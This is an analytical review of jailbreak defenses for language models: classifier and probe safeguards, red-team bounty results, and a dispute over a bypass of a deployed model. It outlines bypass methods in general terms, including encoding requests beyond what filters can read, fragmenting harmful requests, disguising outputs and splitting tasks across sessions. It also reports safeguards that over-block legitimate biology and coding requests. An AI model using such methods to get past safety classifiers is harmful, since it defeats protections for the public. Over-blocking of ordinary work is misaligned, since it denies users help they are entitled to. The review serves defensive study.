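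An experiment led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine, gives some practical evidence that a gap in computing power between filter and model matters. Disguised requests got past the safeguards of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because the models could decode them and the filters could not. The disguise was simple and used no real cryptography. The theoretical results are narrower than the magazine reports. It says they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, but the prompt-filter theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, and neither theorem covers filters that read a model's internal workings.

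The prompt-filter theorem does not explain the failures in the 2024 study either. All six classifiers could read the model's response, and the two that ran on GPT-4o failed even though they were guarding GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

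## Have later defenses for narrow domains held up?

Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, who co-wrote the 2024 study, later worked on a defense that Anthropic now uses in its products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes this defense, a pair of classifiers that guard a model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It and its successors have been much harder to break than the 2024 defenses, but the developers also chose an easier goal.

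### From no harmful answer to no universal jailbreak

Wang and colleagues counted a defense as broken after one competent answer about a bomb. Sharma and colleagues instead try to prevent universal jailbreaks, which effectively give the user a model without safeguards. They define these as methods that reliably draw out detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain.

They most want to stop a non-expert trying to carry out a complicated scientific process. They argue that this person needs help with nearly every step and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten, or that produces only generalities, would be of little use.

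This argument is good for weapons that take many difficult steps to make. It is weaker when the attacker is a trained chemist stuck on a single step, or someone who collects a different narrow jailbreak for each question. It does not apply to the bomb-defense problem, where a single harmful response gave a novice everything they needed.

### The first generation

To build the classifiers, the developers first write a "constitution," a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but block helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and responses for each category. The developers vary these by translating, rewording and adding known jailbreak techniques, then fine-tune the classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, they can edit the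 rules and generate new training data.

One classifier reads the request. The other reads only the response, while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), this output classifier estimates

$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'}),$$

the probability that the complete response will be harmful, given its first $T'$ tokens. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the response off. Users can therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for a check at the end.

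Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six that were about as detailed as the unguarded model's. One apparent full success relied on a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

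The attackers got some harmful information, so the prototype would probably have failed by the 2024 standard. It also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

A second version, built on a smaller model and aimed at chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. In an automated test it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more compute. The developers kept the test attacks out of the training data, but the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers, which made them easier to block than adaptive attacks would have been.

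Longer testing found universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four that worked against the first-generation design. Each got the model to answer all eight questions in a new test with half the detail an unguarded model gives. The attackers reported that finding one took 27 hours on average.

The attackers mainly used two approaches. They scattered a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or they had the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier had not seen. These tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%.

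### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier," which reads the response together with the request, as the 2024 transcript classifier did. It needed 50% more compute than the first-generation system, so they looked for ways to reduce the compute it used.

The largest saving came from a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score:

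$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. The system averages the scores over neighboring tokens to keep one odd word from triggering a block.

The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores:

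$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The theorems of Ball and colleagues don't apply to this system because the probe reads the model's activations.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems in turn. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. They report compute relative to the first generation's classifiers.

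| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real requests refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, down from about 24% for the first generation's classifiers.

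The gain in efficiency is clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first generation's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the chance of finding no more than one is

$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 12\%,$$

so luck could explain the difference. The researchers also changed the guarded model, the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first looks, too. Cunningham and colleagues contrast 0.05% with the 0.38% from the original paper, but their own version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of requests.

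People competing for a reward may also not be the strongest attackers. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In May 2026, four Anthropic researchers reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that an automated attack evaded the company's deployed biology classifiers in 92% to 100% of 25 test queries, while the models lost less than 5% of their ability. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence of how the classifiers would fare against an expert who can automate the search.

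### Does a narrow domain make the attacker's job harder?

The most direct evidence that defending a narrow domain helps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several leading developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's experts needed about 5 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of one model, compared with 10 minutes for another kind of misuse of the same model.

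The Institute offers two explanations. Developers have built extra defenses specifically for biology, and a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to block without hindering users. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that a narrow subject would be easier to defend with the same effort. It does suggest that concentrating effort on one subject improves its defenses. Even so, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

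The number of hours experts need to break a model is a rough measure of its robustness, as the Institute's Xander Davies acknowledges (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). It depends on what the attackers already know. In another comparison, the Institute's experts broke one model in 10 minutes with a public attack, but needed more than seven hours to invent a new one for a model released six months later. A novice would take far longer to invent such an attack, but could copy a published one in minutes. Automation also replaces expert time with computing time, which a count of expert hours mostly leaves out.

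Another measure of a defense is how much money it takes to break it. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). The 2024 study allowed attackers to spend $2,000, and they needed only one harmful answer.

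### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave the version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow the January design, with a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that examines whatever the probe flags. When they block a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, usually answers it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, its report on the model's testing, describes breaking these safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)."

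Cybersecurity is an awkward subject to forbid because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw may want to exploit it or fix it. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model.

Within days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

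Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the bypass as minor. The company found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities behind it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, and other researchers could repeat the comparison if they had the report.

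The government took the bypass more seriously. Officials called it a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner," according to Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Hayum wrote the analysis for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, while Fable 5 was still offline, and he considered the bypass's severity unresolved. He argued that jailbreaks will keep appearing and that the government needs a standing process to reproduce them, judge their severity and respond in proportion. He also noted that the UK Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and for longer tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model.

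Government testers later seem to have moved closer to Anthropic's view. The company reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong."

The new safeguards include a classifier trained to stop the reported technique, which it does in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users face these extra false alarms even though, by Anthropic's own account, the technique had exposed nothing dangerous.

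### A scale for judging severity

Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is, or even what counts as one. Around the time of the Amazon report, a hacker publicly claimed a different jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. The rating depends on four scores:

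- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with
- ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Evaluators add up the scores and may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the capability gain score is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. The Amazon bypass would presumably get that rating if Anthropic's tests are right.

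The 2024 study also disregarded answers that gave attackers no new information, but it compared each answer only with what the attacker had supplied. The proposed scale compares it with everything else that is widely available, including rival models. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw is serious in December 2021, before other tools can find it, and rates zero today. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the scale a poor measure of a defense's robustness, because a classifier that lets the same jailbreaks through will get better ratings as rival models improve.

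### Later changes to Fable's safeguards

Fable 5's biology safeguards show how much a wide safety margin can restrict legitimate use. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), everyday health questions and clinical work should now get through far more often. The system still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers cannot yet rely on Fable 5.

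In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards and a wide margin for cybersecurity, but fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak." This is much weaker than claiming that nobody can jailbreak the model, since Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use. In one outside test, an automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and for none of 100 plainly harmful ones.

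Another outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions the testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model what they were for. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own. Still, a classifier that judges one exchange at a time is unlikely to detect a plan spread over several conversations, even in a narrow domain.
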